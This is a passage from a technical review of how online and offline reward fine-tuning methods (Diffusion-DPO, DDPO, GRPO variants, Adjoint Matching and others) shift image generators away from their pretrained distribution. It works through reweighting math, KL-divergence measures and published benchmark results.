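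DDPO's negative weights are also less of a problem for the imitation reading than Diffusion-DPO's. Adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change DDPO's expected gradient. In terms of denoising, the constant adds a term that trains the model to imitate its own images, which an ideal model already does perfectly. Adding 1.34 to advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 gives weights of 0, 0.89, 1.79 and 2.68, which have the same average effect. On average, then, the first update on a fresh batch is ordinary reweighted imitation with no negative weights.

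When other generators made the images, adding a constant to Diffusion-DPO's weights would change the update by training the model to imitate those generators. If the pairs came from the reference model, Diffusion-DPO's first update would point, on average, in the same direction as fine-tuning on the winners. With Pick-a-Pic, the two directions differ. Fine-tuning on the winners moves the model toward everything they have in common, including the general style and quality of the generators that made them. Diffusion-DPO also subtracts the losers, which came from the same generators. This cancels much of what the winners and losers share, so in this respect Diffusion-DPO imitates its dataset less than fine-tuning does. This difference may be one reason fine-tuning on the winners scored so much higher in Li and colleagues' tests.

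### Repeating the reweighting

If one online update is close to reweighted imitation, the larger difference from offline training must come from repeating the update. Suppose 1% of a model's images for some prompt are of a certain type, and images of this type have a reward of 1 while all others have 0. With β = 1, reward-weighted regression gives images of this type a weight of e, about 2.72, and all others a weight of 1. The table shows what happens if the model fits the weighted images exactly, generates new ones and repeats the process with the same weights.

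| Rounds | Share of the image type | KL divergence from the start (nats) | Equivalent single tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | β = 1 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.33 | β = 1/3 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.1 | β = 1/5 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 4.6 | β = 1/10 |

Each round multiplies the type's probability by e relative to the rest, so ten rounds multiply it by e¹⁰, about 22,000. One round with β ten times smaller would have the same effect. Ten passes over the original weighted images would leave the model at 2.7%, because it would be fitting the same distribution each time.

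An offline method could in principle use the smaller β from the start, but 1,000 images from the original model contain only about ten of the right type. With a weight of 22,000 on each, the model would learn almost entirely from those ten images and would probably memorize them. If the model generates new images every round, about 600 per 1,000 are of the right type after five rounds, so the sixth round has far more varied examples. Fresh sampling doesn't change the target in this example, but it makes a strong tilt much easier to learn.

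Yang and colleagues' experiment with reward-weighted training shows how quickly rounds can add up. Their theorem applies to images from the pretrained model, but they generated 64 new images after every two updates, or about 1,000 times in the whole run. The guarantee of reaching a single tilted distribution therefore no longer held. The run wasn't equivalent to 1,000 full rounds either, because two updates are far too few to fit each batch exactly. The weights also rose steeply with reward. With their settings, an image scoring 0.001 above the baseline counted about seven times as much as one at the baseline.

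Penalizing distance from a reference model can stop the tilt from accumulating over rounds, but only if the reference stays fixed. A KL penalty toward the pretrained model sets a fixed limit on the total tilt. In their experiments, Xue and colleagues instead penalized distance from a running average of recent models, which changes during training. Offline training can also apply the tilt repeatedly on a fixed dataset, as when Kang and colleagues kept replacing Diffusion-DPO's reference model with the current one.

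Repeated tilting, like a single tilt, can't create an image type that has zero probability. In practice, much the same is true of extremely rare types. A batch of 100 images will lack a type with a probability of 1% more than a third of the time, and a type with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear in a training run. Exact reweighting would raise the rarer type's share to about a third after 20 rounds, but a program can't assign a weight to an image that never appears in training.

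In a neural network, however, an update on one image also changes the probability of others, so the model can start to produce new images. In the one-number example from the previous section, the model can shift its whole bell curve. Four rounds with β = 1 would move the mean to 4, beyond the largest of the original 1,000 samples. Reweighting accounts for which images training directly makes more or less likely, but the network's generalization determines what else changes. The same applies to Diffusion-DPO, whose outputs can move away from both images in a pair.

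Calling offline training "only imitation" can therefore give a false sense of safety. If a model generates the pairs and is then trained to fit the winners exactly, an output that occurs once in a million images can become at most twice as common. Ten such rounds, each with new images and choices, could make it up to 1,024 times as common, or about one in a thousand. Diffusion-DPO has no comparable limit, even on a fixed dataset, because its negative weights can make an output more likely without any example of it. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are safe depends on the model's behaviour resembling its examples, so it applies most directly to a single round with modest, non-negative weights, and less with each further round.

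## How far does each method move a model from its pretraining distribution?

Drift is the distance between a tuned model's images and those of its reference model. The theory of repeated reweighting shows how far a model could drift, but actual drift also depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the restraints used in training, so it has to be measured. Researchers estimate the KL divergence between denoising paths, compare two sets of finished images, or check how much the images for one prompt still vary, though all of these measures have faults. Comparing drift between methods is also of little use if they reached different rewards, because a method can have low drift simply because it barely raised the reward.

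### Divergence between denoising paths

The natural measure would be the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images. Because image probabilities are so expensive to compute, researchers use the divergence between whole denoising paths instead, as DPOK's penalty does. For the memoryless sampler that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use, with time running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image), their formulas give

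KL(paths) = E ∫ t/(1 − t) · ‖v − v_ref‖² dt

Here v and v_ref are the two models' velocities at the same noisy image, and the average is over paths that the tuned model generates. Because of the factor t/(1 − t), a difference between the velocities at t = 0.9 counts 81 times as much as an equally large one at t = 0.1.

The path divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between finished images, because it splits into two parts:

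KL(paths) = KL(images) + E KL(paths leading to a given image)

The last term is never negative, and it can be large. Suppose a sampler draws an intermediate number and then a final number, each independently from N(0, 1). If training shifts the intermediate number's mean to 3 and leaves the final number alone, the path divergence is 4.5 nats, even though the distribution of finished samples is unchanged.

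The bound can also be exact. In the one-number example, the ideal memoryless process has a path divergence of 1/(2β²), equal to the divergence between the finished samples, because tilting the distribution changes how often each result occurs but not the paths that lead to it. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal tuned process has this property in general. Real training stops short of the ideal, so the gap between the two divergences is usually unknown.

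The penalties in training code are often cruder than the formula. As Passaro and colleagues explain, many methods penalize the squared difference between velocities, with a weighting over time chosen by rule of thumb. Methods that train with a denoising loss also compare the velocities on finished images with fresh noise added, instead of along the sampler's own paths. These penalties are useful restraints, but they aren't divergences in nats. With a deterministic sampler, the path divergence isn't finite if the velocities differ, because each starting noise leads to exactly one path under each model.

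Diffusion-DPO's derivation also uses the path divergence, as Li and colleagues note, but its loss never computes a divergence on the tuned model's own images. A brief search found no published KL measurement for a model tuned with Diffusion-DPO. Kang and colleagues kept a running estimate of how far their reference model had moved, which is close to such a measurement, but they computed it on the dataset's preferred images, which may look quite different from the tuned model's own.

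### Comparing finished images

The Fréchet distance compares two sets of images through a feature network, a network trained on images whose internal activations summarize what a picture contains. A program computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features for each set, and then

FD = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr( Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_q^½ Σ_p Σ_q^½)^½ )

With a single feature, this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It ignores all other differences between the distributions. For example, the distance is zero between a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and a distribution that takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability.

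The best-known version, FID, uses the Inception-v3 network and usually compares generated images with real photographs. Passaro and colleagues compare the tuned model with the pretrained one, separately for each prompt, so that mismatches between the pretrained model and real photographs don't affect the result. They also report the distance using features from DINOv2, a newer network, because earlier research found that Inception features match human judgments of modern generators poorly. With only 64 images per prompt, the values are far larger than usual FID scores, and only comparisons between them are meaningful.

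DreamSim diversity measures variety within one model's images. DreamSim is a network trained to match people's judgments of visual similarity. If z(x) is its description of image x, scaled to length 1, the diversity for a prompt is

Div = E[ 1 − z(x) · z(x′) ]

where x and x′ are independent images for that prompt. If the model always makes the same picture, the value is zero.

Diversity is a poor measure of drift because its formula doesn't include the reference model. A model that switched from varied photographs to equally varied cartoons would drift far without losing diversity. Some loss of diversity is also desirable, such as when a model stops generating images with the wrong number of objects.

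Sampling settings also affect measured diversity. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, who report diversity on a different scale from Passaro and colleagues, found that their untuned model scored 53.6 with 40 steps of the random sampler but 5.1 with 10 steps, when its images matched their prompts very badly. They also varied the weight of classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence during sampling. As they raised it from 0 to 1 to 4, the diversity of one tuned model fell from 37.2 to 28.9 to 23.5. A comparison of training methods therefore has to hold the sampler and the guidance fixed.

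### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n images, gives a sense of what a nat means. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) states the bound

KL(best of n ‖ reference) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

If no images tie in score, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, let u be the share of the reference model's images that score below a given image. Under the reference model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n images, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

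The table assumes that rewards are normally distributed. The last column uses the limit σ√(2K) from the first section and gives gains in standard deviations of the reward.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average gain | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n sampling comes within about a tenth of the largest gain possible for a given amount of drift from the pretraining distribution, so its drift is roughly the minimum required for a given improvement. Training can move the model much further for the same gain.

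Ties in reward make the true divergence smaller. In the earlier example, 10% of the reference model's images have correct hands and the reward is either 1 or 0. Picking the best of 16 raises the share to 81%, and the divergence is 1.42 nats instead of 1.84. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes estimating the divergence from how probable the chosen output was under the reference model.

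If the pairs come from the model itself and the labels always follow the reward, a model that perfectly imitates the winners is equivalent to picking the best of two samples (n = 2). A second round, with new pairs from the updated model, is equivalent to picking the best of four, and four rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 16. This comparison doesn't apply to pairs from other generators.

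How far reweighted imitation moves a model depends on the weights. Fan and colleagues' supervised baseline weights each image's denoising loss by its reward. They reduce the movement with a KL penalty computed on the pretrained model's images, which amounts to adding a constant γ to every reward. With γ = 1, an image with correct hands has a weight of 2 and any other image a weight of 1, so the share of images with correct hands rises only from 10% to 18% and the model moves 0.03 nats. With γ = 0.1, the share rises to 55% and the model moves 0.63 nats. With γ = 0, only the correct images count, and fitting them perfectly moves the model 2.3 nats.

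### One base model, several methods

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tuned the same flow-matching model with several methods for roughly the same amount of time, using ImageReward as the training reward. ClipScore measures how well an image fits its prompt, and PickScore and HPSv2 are preference scores not used in training. The table shows results with the deterministic sampler and no guidance, averaged over three runs. The continuous and discrete adjoint methods are older ways of solving the control problem that Adjoint Matching solves by regression.

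| Method | ImageReward | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | −0.92 | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO | −0.96 | 27.8 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 0.71 | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.25 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 0.42 | 30.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Continuous adjoint, β = 0.00008 | −0.25 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
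| Discrete adjoint, β = 0.00008 | −0.55 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 0.45 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.0004 | 0.67 | 31.6 | 19.7 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 0.78 | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

DPO kept nearly all of the original variety, while DRaFT-1 lost about half of it. But DPO's ImageReward was no better than the untuned model's, and its other scores were slightly worse, so the row can't show that DPO achieves improvements with less drift.

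The DPO run also wasn't offline, because Domingo-Enrich and colleagues generated the pairs with the current model. They scored the images with ImageReward instead of using human choices, and used the rewards to give each image a Bradley–Terry probability of winning rather than picking a winner. By contrast, they describe the original Diffusion-DPO data as curated, high-quality images from other sources. They translate Diffusion-DPO's recommended β of 2,000 to 5,000 into 4,000 to 10,000 in their notation, but don't state which value they used. They conclude that DPO on a model's own images isn't competitive when the base model isn't already good.

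The labels may be part of the reason the model moved so little. When the labels are probabilities, training stops changing the model once the implicit reward gap equals the ImageReward gap. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues multiplied the same reward by at least 1,000 for Adjoint Matching. The published Diffusion-DPO model, which was trained on human choices among other generators' images, raised ImageReward in Li and colleagues' tests, so this failure doesn't generalize to ordinary offline training.

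Shorter runs from the same paper allow a rough comparison at equal reward. After 1,000 updates instead of 4,000, DRaFT-1 had an ImageReward of 0.63 and a diversity of 38.5. Adjoint Matching with β = 0.0004 had 0.67 and 39.9, the same within the margin of error. Results with the random sampler were also close, at 0.91 and 35.2 for the short DRaFT-1 run and 0.88 and 34.5 for Adjoint Matching with β = 0.00008. Much of DRaFT-1's larger loss of diversity in the table therefore comes from pushing the reward further. Adjoint Matching still scored better on HPSv2 in both comparisons, so it seems to have gained more real quality for the same loss of diversity. ReFL did worse than either, with a diversity of 32.7 at a reward of 0.71.

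The results also show that β alone doesn't determine drift. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues repeated Adjoint Matching with β still at 0.00008, but raised the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ and slightly increased momentum. With the random sampler, ImageReward rose from 0.88 to 1.13 and diversity fell from 34.5 to 26.7. Both runs had the same tilted distribution as their target, so at least one of them didn't reach it.

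### Drift at equal reward

Passaro and colleagues compare online methods at equal reward. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to compose objects correctly, with GenEval as the reward, and evaluated the first saved model from each method to reach a given score. Their baseline, RAM, uses an advantage-weighted denoising loss like AWM's and pulls the model's velocity toward the pretrained model's with strength β. This β isn't on the same scale as Adjoint Matching's.

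They then added a second reward that depends on the whole set of generated images. One version comes from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions based on average distances between samples. It gives image x the extra reward

E‖x − x′‖ᵇ − E‖x − y‖ᵇ

where x′ is another image from the current model, y is an image from the pretrained model, and b is 1.75. The first term rewards an image for differing from the model's other images for that prompt, which discourages collapse. The second penalizes it for lying far from what the pretrained model would have made. The program computes both distances on the generator's compressed version of the image, so it needs no separate feature network. Other versions use the Fréchet distance or DreamSim diversity in the same way.

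The table shows the results at a GenEval score of 0.95. The results for RAM and its variants are averages over three runs, and the others are from single models. DiffusionNFT is another online method that uses a denoising loss.

| Method | Fréchet distance (Inception) | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 0.302 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114 | 0.155 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144 | 0.109 |
| AWM | 159 | 0.095 |
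| RAM, β = 1 | 133 | 0.163 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 117 | 0.170 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 113 | 0.184 |
| RAM, β = 2, with MMD reward | 111 | 0.200 |
| RAM, β = 2, with Fréchet reward | 111 | 0.199 |
| RAM, β = 2, with DreamSim reward | 115 | 0.218 |

Online methods differ greatly in how far they move a model, even when they reach the same reward, so knowing that a method is online is little help in predicting its drift. AWM lost about two-thirds of the original variety, Flow-GRPO about half, and RAM with the DreamSim reward a little over a quarter.

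By this yardstick, the reward itself seems to require much less drift. The untuned model scores 0.63. If it succeeded 63% of the time on every prompt, generating three images and keeping a correct one if there is one would raise the score to 0.95 and move the model only 0.29 nats. Prompts on which the model almost always fails would require more drift. Selection would also remove some variety by dropping wrong images, but it would keep the correct images in their original proportions, whereas the tuned models seem to have narrowed the range of correct images too.

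Most of this narrowing happened early. With β = 1, RAM's diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179 in the first 30 training steps, or about 35,000 images, although the three runs needed 100 to 210 steps to reach a score of 0.95. ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 over the same 30 steps. It scores each image separately, so similarity between the images for a prompt doesn't affect it.

Raising β reduces drift only up to a point. With β = 4, training was unstable in all three runs. The score peaked after 170 to 240 steps and then declined, and at least one run never reached 0.95. In a second task, where the model had to write given words in the image, raising β from 2 to 4 lowered the Fréchet distance at a score of 0.96 from 219 to 138, but raising β to 5 lowered it only to 137. At β = 4, adding the MMD reward lowered the distance to 125, and adding the Fréchet reward lowered it to 121. Both versions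 took more training to reach that score than RAM alone did.

A penalty on the images themselves removed some drift that a larger β did not, which is evidence that the velocity penalty is an incomplete proxy for drift. The advantage is less clear on GenEval at 0.95, where the Fréchet distances of 111 and 113 are within the variation between runs, though the gain in diversity is more convincing. None of the methods computes KL divergence between finished images, so the experiment doesn't show that it would be a bad measure of drift. Passaro and colleagues also didn't test an offline method, so their results don't show whether Diffusion-DPO would drift less at the same reward.

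### Evidence from language models

A language model's KL divergence from its reference model is easy to estimate, so researchers can plot reward against divergence and compare methods across the whole curve. Rafailov and colleagues did this for DPO in 2023. They trained a small language model, GPT-2-large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, and the preference pairs came from the reference model. They measured reward and divergence regularly during 22 runs with different settings. At the same divergence, DPO had a higher reward than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard online method at the time, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

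That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers one easy task, one small model and one version of PPO. The preference pairs were also unusually favourable, since the model being trained could have produced both answers in each pair. The result still shows that an offline method can move a model a substantial distance and gain a lot of reward for that distance.

Other evidence suggests that online training can stay closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) compared how much the two methods make a model forget abilities it had before tuning. Reinforcement learning performed about as well as supervised fine-tuning on new tasks and consistently caused less forgetting. Under both methods, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. The same relationship appeared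 in a small network that classified handwritten digits.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a task often has many good solutions and online training tends toward those closest to the original model. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that A and B are both correct. Online training can make C rarer. If C disappears and A and B keep their proportions, the model has moved 0.11 nats. Supervised training on examples that all give B would move it 1.2 nats for the same accuracy. Reinforcement learning drifts less in this example only because it doesn't have to copy someone else's choice between equally good answers.

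Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by generating training examples from a model already tuned with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on those examples gave the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting as reinforcement learning. They conclude that the distribution a model learns determines how much it forgets, whatever the algorithm. For image generators, this would suggest that fine-tuning on other generators' winning images is more likely to cause forgetting than fine-tuning on the model's own. But the study compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't establish that online training causes less forgetting than Diffusion-DPO.

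Studies also disagree on how closely forgetting follows KL divergence. The textbook reports that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less divergence and less forgetting with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. The paper also notes that the earlier evidence came mostly from synthetic tasks.

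Both papers put the original model first in the divergence, as in KL(p_ref ‖ p), which makes it sensitive to outputs that the trained model no longer produces. The usual KL penalty reverses the order, so a model can forget outputs even when the penalty is small.

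## Is it the fresh samples or the update rule that makes online training stronger?

Diffusion-DPO usually trains on old images and a policy gradient on new ones, and the two methods also turn images into weight updates differently. To separate these effects, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. The few experiments that come close suggest that both matter, and that the value of new images depends on the update rule. New images tend to help methods that compare good images with bad ones, but they can make plain imitation worse.

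### One reward, four update rules

The Flow-GRPO paper has the most direct comparison in its appendix. Liu and colleagues trained the same base model with four update rules, using GenEval as the reward in one task and PickScore in another. At each step, the model generated a group of images for a prompt and the reward function scored them. The group size was the same for every rule.

| Update rule | What it uses from each group |
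|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The highest-scoring image |
| Weighted regression | All images, with positive weights that rise with the score |
| DPO | The highest-scoring image as winner, the lowest as loser |
| GRPO | All images, with positive and negative advantages |

Every rule except GRPO ran in two versions, which differ only in how recent the image-generating model is. In the offline version, the untuned model generates all the images. In the online version, the latest model replaces the generator every 40 steps. "Offline" is narrower here than in Diffusion-DPO, which used images from other generators and labels from people.

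GRPO beat all the others by a wide margin. Online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO. Fine-tuning on the best image improved over time, but weighted regression did not. Fresher images therefore helped DPO, and GRPO was stronger than DPO even when both trained on images from recent models.

Liu and colleagues introduced the winning method and ran the baselines themselves, so the baselines may have had less tuning. They did search over β for online DPO, the strongest baseline. Lowering β, which loosens the restraint on the model, didn't always help, and training collapsed when β was too small, so lowering it alone would not have closed the gap.

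GRPO trains on new images from the current model at every step, while online DPO trains on images from a model up to 40 steps old. GRPO's lead over online DPO could therefore come partly from fresher images. The experiment also doesn't include a GRPO run on the untuned model's images, so it doesn't show how much of the lead would remain on old data.

DPO also uses only two images from each group. Using more images can't fully explain GRPO's lead, though, because weighted regression used every image and did not improve.

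### Why weighted regression falls behind

Black and colleagues found in 2023 that policy gradients beat weighted regression when both methods train on fresh images. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images with small files, large files or high aesthetic scores. Each prompt named one of 398 animals in the file-size tasks and one of 45 in the aesthetic task. Weighted regression ran for many rounds, each using new images from the latest model. For the same number of scored images, DDPO, the policy gradient method, reached a clearly higher reward on all three tasks. Weighted regression did about equally well with exponential weights and with a simple threshold.

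Black and colleagues argue that weighted regression does worse than DDPO because it relies on an approximate likelihood, which DDPO avoids. Later evidence makes this explanation look incomplete, because advantage weighted matching (AWM) uses the same denoising loss as weighted regression and still trained faster than Flow-GRPO. AWM's weights average zero for each prompt, which is one way it differs from weighted regression.

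In the one-number example, let each sample be x = m + z, where z is standard normal noise, and let its weight be 1 + 0.1z, so that better samples count slightly more. The update to m from one sample is (1 + 0.1z)z, which averages 0.1 but has a standard deviation of 1.0, so the noise is ten times the signal. A baseline subtracts the average weight of 1, leaving an update of 0.1z², which has the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.14.

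Fine-tuning on the best of 24 samples has no baseline either, but it selects so strongly that it doesn't need one. The largest of 24 values of z averages about 1.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Weighted regression selects much less strongly if its weights are close together. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the softmax doesn't rescale them, the best image in a group gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst. This could explain why fine-tuning improved in the Flow-GRPO comparison and weighted regression didn't, although Liu and colleagues don't report how they scaled the rewards.

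### When fresh images make training worse

*Towards General Preference Alignment*, which compares online and offline training (see the first section), shows the opposite effect for fine-tuning. Its offline runs use human choices from Pick-a-Pic. In its online runs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates eight images per prompt in ten denoising steps, and five scoring models rank them. The images with the best and worst average ranks become the winner and loser, and fine-tuning uses only the winners.

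The table shows how often *Towards General Preference Alignment* found that the tuned model's image scored higher than the original model's, in percent.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, offline | 73.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning, online | 40.4 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 50.9 |
| DPO, offline | 73.3 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
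| DPO, online | 77.4 | 82.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 73.4 | 74.8 |

Switching to fresh images raised DPO's average by about 10 points and lowered fine-tuning's by about 20. On the fixed dataset, fine-tuning beat DPO on four of the five metrics, although the paper's text ranks preference methods above fine-tuning. On fresh images, DPO beat fine-tuning on all five.

How much fresh images help depends on the update rule. Fine-tuning copies the flaws of the ten-step images, while in DPO the flaws shared by the winning and losing images largely cancel. The difference was greater on SDXL, the larger generator. Online fine-tuning made it worse than the untuned model, with average win rates of 38% to 43% on three sets of prompts, while online DPO reached 72% to 75%.

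The two DPO runs differed in their labels as well as their images. The five models that ranked the online pairs also evaluated the results, whereas offline DPO learned from human choices. The best and worst of eight images also probably differ more than the two images in a typical Pick-a-Pic pair. Some of online DPO's 10-point gain may therefore come from labels that match the test better. Online fine-tuning had the same advantage and still did badly, so the evidence that fresh images hurt fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence that they helped DPO.

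The update rule still made a difference when the images were fresh. The paper's own method, Diff.-NPO, is based on a game in which the model tries to win comparisons against its previous version. In practice, it is online DPO with a different reference, which gives equal weight to the pretrained model and the previous model. With images generated and ranked in the same way, changing the reference raised the average win rate from 74.8% to 78.5% and ImageReward from 0.69 to 0.89. When the previous model had eight-ninths of the weight, ImageReward was 0.81.

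Fresh images can also fail to help DPO. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' experiment from the previous section, online DPO did not raise the ImageReward score.

### Reusing old images in GRPO

If GRPO's strength depends on every image being new, adding old ones should weaken it. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that stores and reuses successful images. This version keeps at most one high-reward image per prompt, along with the denoising steps that produced it. The rewards of stored images decay over time so that newer images can replace them. Most groups in a batch contain only new images, but a minority include one stored image among the new ones.

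A stored image comes from an older model, p_off, rather than from the model at the start of the current update, p_old. Putting p_off directly into GRPO's importance ratio gives

( p_old / p_off ) · ( p_θ / p_old ) = p_θ / p_off

Clipping then limits the distance from a model that may be many updates old, which isn't its purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that it cut off more than 40% of the stored samples. Their solution leaves the usual ratio p_θ / p_old inside the clipping and multiplies the whole objective for a stored image by a separate correction:

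Πₜ p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_off(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

With this change, clipping removed only 11.8% of the stored samples.

The product becomes unreliable near the end of denoising because the sampler adds very little noise there. Each step's bell curve is narrow, so a small difference between two models' predictions can change the probability enormously. The program therefore keeps only the earlier part of a stored run and regenerates the last steps with the current model.

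On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, OP-GRPO needed on average 34.2% of Flow-GRPO's training steps to reach Flow-GRPO's final score.

| Reward | Training steps | Flow-GRPO | OP-GRPO | Best, Flow-GRPO | Best, OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 1,020 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Text accuracy | 720 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PickScore | 720 | 22.19 | 23.27 | 23.32 | 23.64 |

Reusing some old images made GRPO faster without lowering its best score, probably because the stored images are successes. If every new image for a hard prompt fails, adding one stored success gives the group differing rewards, so GRPO can still learn from it.

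The method still depends on mostly fresh data. Training diverged without the correction for old images and became unstable when the program kept the last denoising steps. Taking 5% of the training data from the store sped up convergence by only 23.1%. Raising the share to 25% made training faster but less stable, and it could diverge. Black and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off in DDPO. Making several updates per batch, which left the images slightly outdated, worked a little better than making one, probably because it allowed more updates for the same number of scored images.

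### Fresh images without fresh judgments

Online training normally needs a reward function to score the new images. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator itself to score them. It first tunes the generator with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human-labelled pairs, about 6% of Pick-a-Pic v2. The tuned model then generates eight images per prompt and ranks them by its implicit reward, with the original model as the reference. The highest- and lowest-ranked images form a new pair. *SAIL* mixes these pairs with human-labelled ones, runs DPO again from the latest model, and repeats the process.

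The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.62 | −0.01 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| DPO on 50,000 pairs | 20.80 | 0.07 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| The same, plus three rounds of SAIL | 21.00 | 0.23 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| DPO on all pairs | 21.07 | 0.21 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| The same, plus two rounds of SAIL | 21.27 | 0.43 | 5.60 | 26.81 |

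Three rounds of SAIL brought the model trained on 50,000 pairs slightly above full Diffusion-DPO on three of the four metrics and slightly below it on PickScore. Two rounds also improved the model trained on all the pairs, although no person had judged any of the new images.

These gains may not come from the fresh images, because each round also adds updates and replaces the reference model with the latest one, which lets the model move further. Kang and colleagues raised scores by replacing the reference while training on a fixed dataset. A run with the same extra updates and reference changes on the old pairs would isolate the effect of the new images, but He and colleagues don't report one.

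Their other tests show that the results depend on where the rankings come from. After the first DPO stage, they trained one model on its own rankings and another on an aesthetic predictor's rankings. The predictor's rankings led to a higher aesthetic score (5.53 against 5.46) but a lower ImageReward (0.09 against 0.11). HPSv2 was also lower, at 26.35 against 26.49, and slightly below its value before the extra round.

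Leaving out the human pairs also weakened training. PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86 in the second round, while with the usual mixture it reached 20.95. Images from different starting noise became more alike, and the model became less accurate at judging them.

### Scores instead of pairs on a fixed dataset

The opposite test keeps the images fixed and gives the update rule a richer signal. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated 16 images per prompt before training and stored a reward for each. It trained on groups of six images, using the same kind of cross-entropy loss as Li and colleagues' many-image version of Diffusion-DPO, and set each image's target share from the stored rewards. GDRO first divides these rewards by 0.05, so an image whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gets a target share 7.4 times as large. The program calculates the loss for the whole group, removes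 the image with the highest reward, and repeats this until only one image remains.

As in Diffusion-DPO, training could make the model worse at denoising even the best image, so Wang and colleagues added the ordinary denoising loss on that image. They tested the method on FLUX.1 Dev with GenEval and a text-rendering task.

| Method | Text accuracy | GPU hours | GenEval | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
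| Untuned model | 0.58 | – | 0.62 | – |
| Offline DPO, near collapse | 0.82 | – | 0.65 | – |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 30 | 0.85 | 68 |
| Flow-GRPO, at a similar score | 0.87 | 60 | 0.85 | 250 |
| Flow-GRPO, later in the run | 0.95 | 149 | 0.89 | 340 |

Much of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO therefore disappeared without any fresh images. Group size seems to have been decisive. Training was smooth with four, six or eight images per group, but with two it was unstable and collapsed, even though it used the scores and the extra denoising loss.

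The saving in GPU hours is harder to judge because the paper calls them training hours and doesn't say whether they include generating the dataset. For the text task, the dataset contains about 314,000 images, 16 for each of 19,653 prompts. Flow-GRPO, at 576 images per step, needed only about 92,000 to reach the same score. If the hours leave out generation, a single GDRO run may save little or nothing, although developers can reuse the images for many runs.

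GDRO also needed careful tuning of β. On the text task, a β of 12 worked well, while 6 raised the score quickly before the images deteriorated. On GenEval, 6 worked better than 12, and 4 caused a collapse. Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting the number and position of objects requires larger changes to an image than correcting its text. They also acknowledge that the lack of exploration may limit offline training. A fixed set can't contain the new kinds of success a model discovers during training, and GDRO's reported scores are lower than Flow-GRPO's highest.

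### Evidence from language models and production systems

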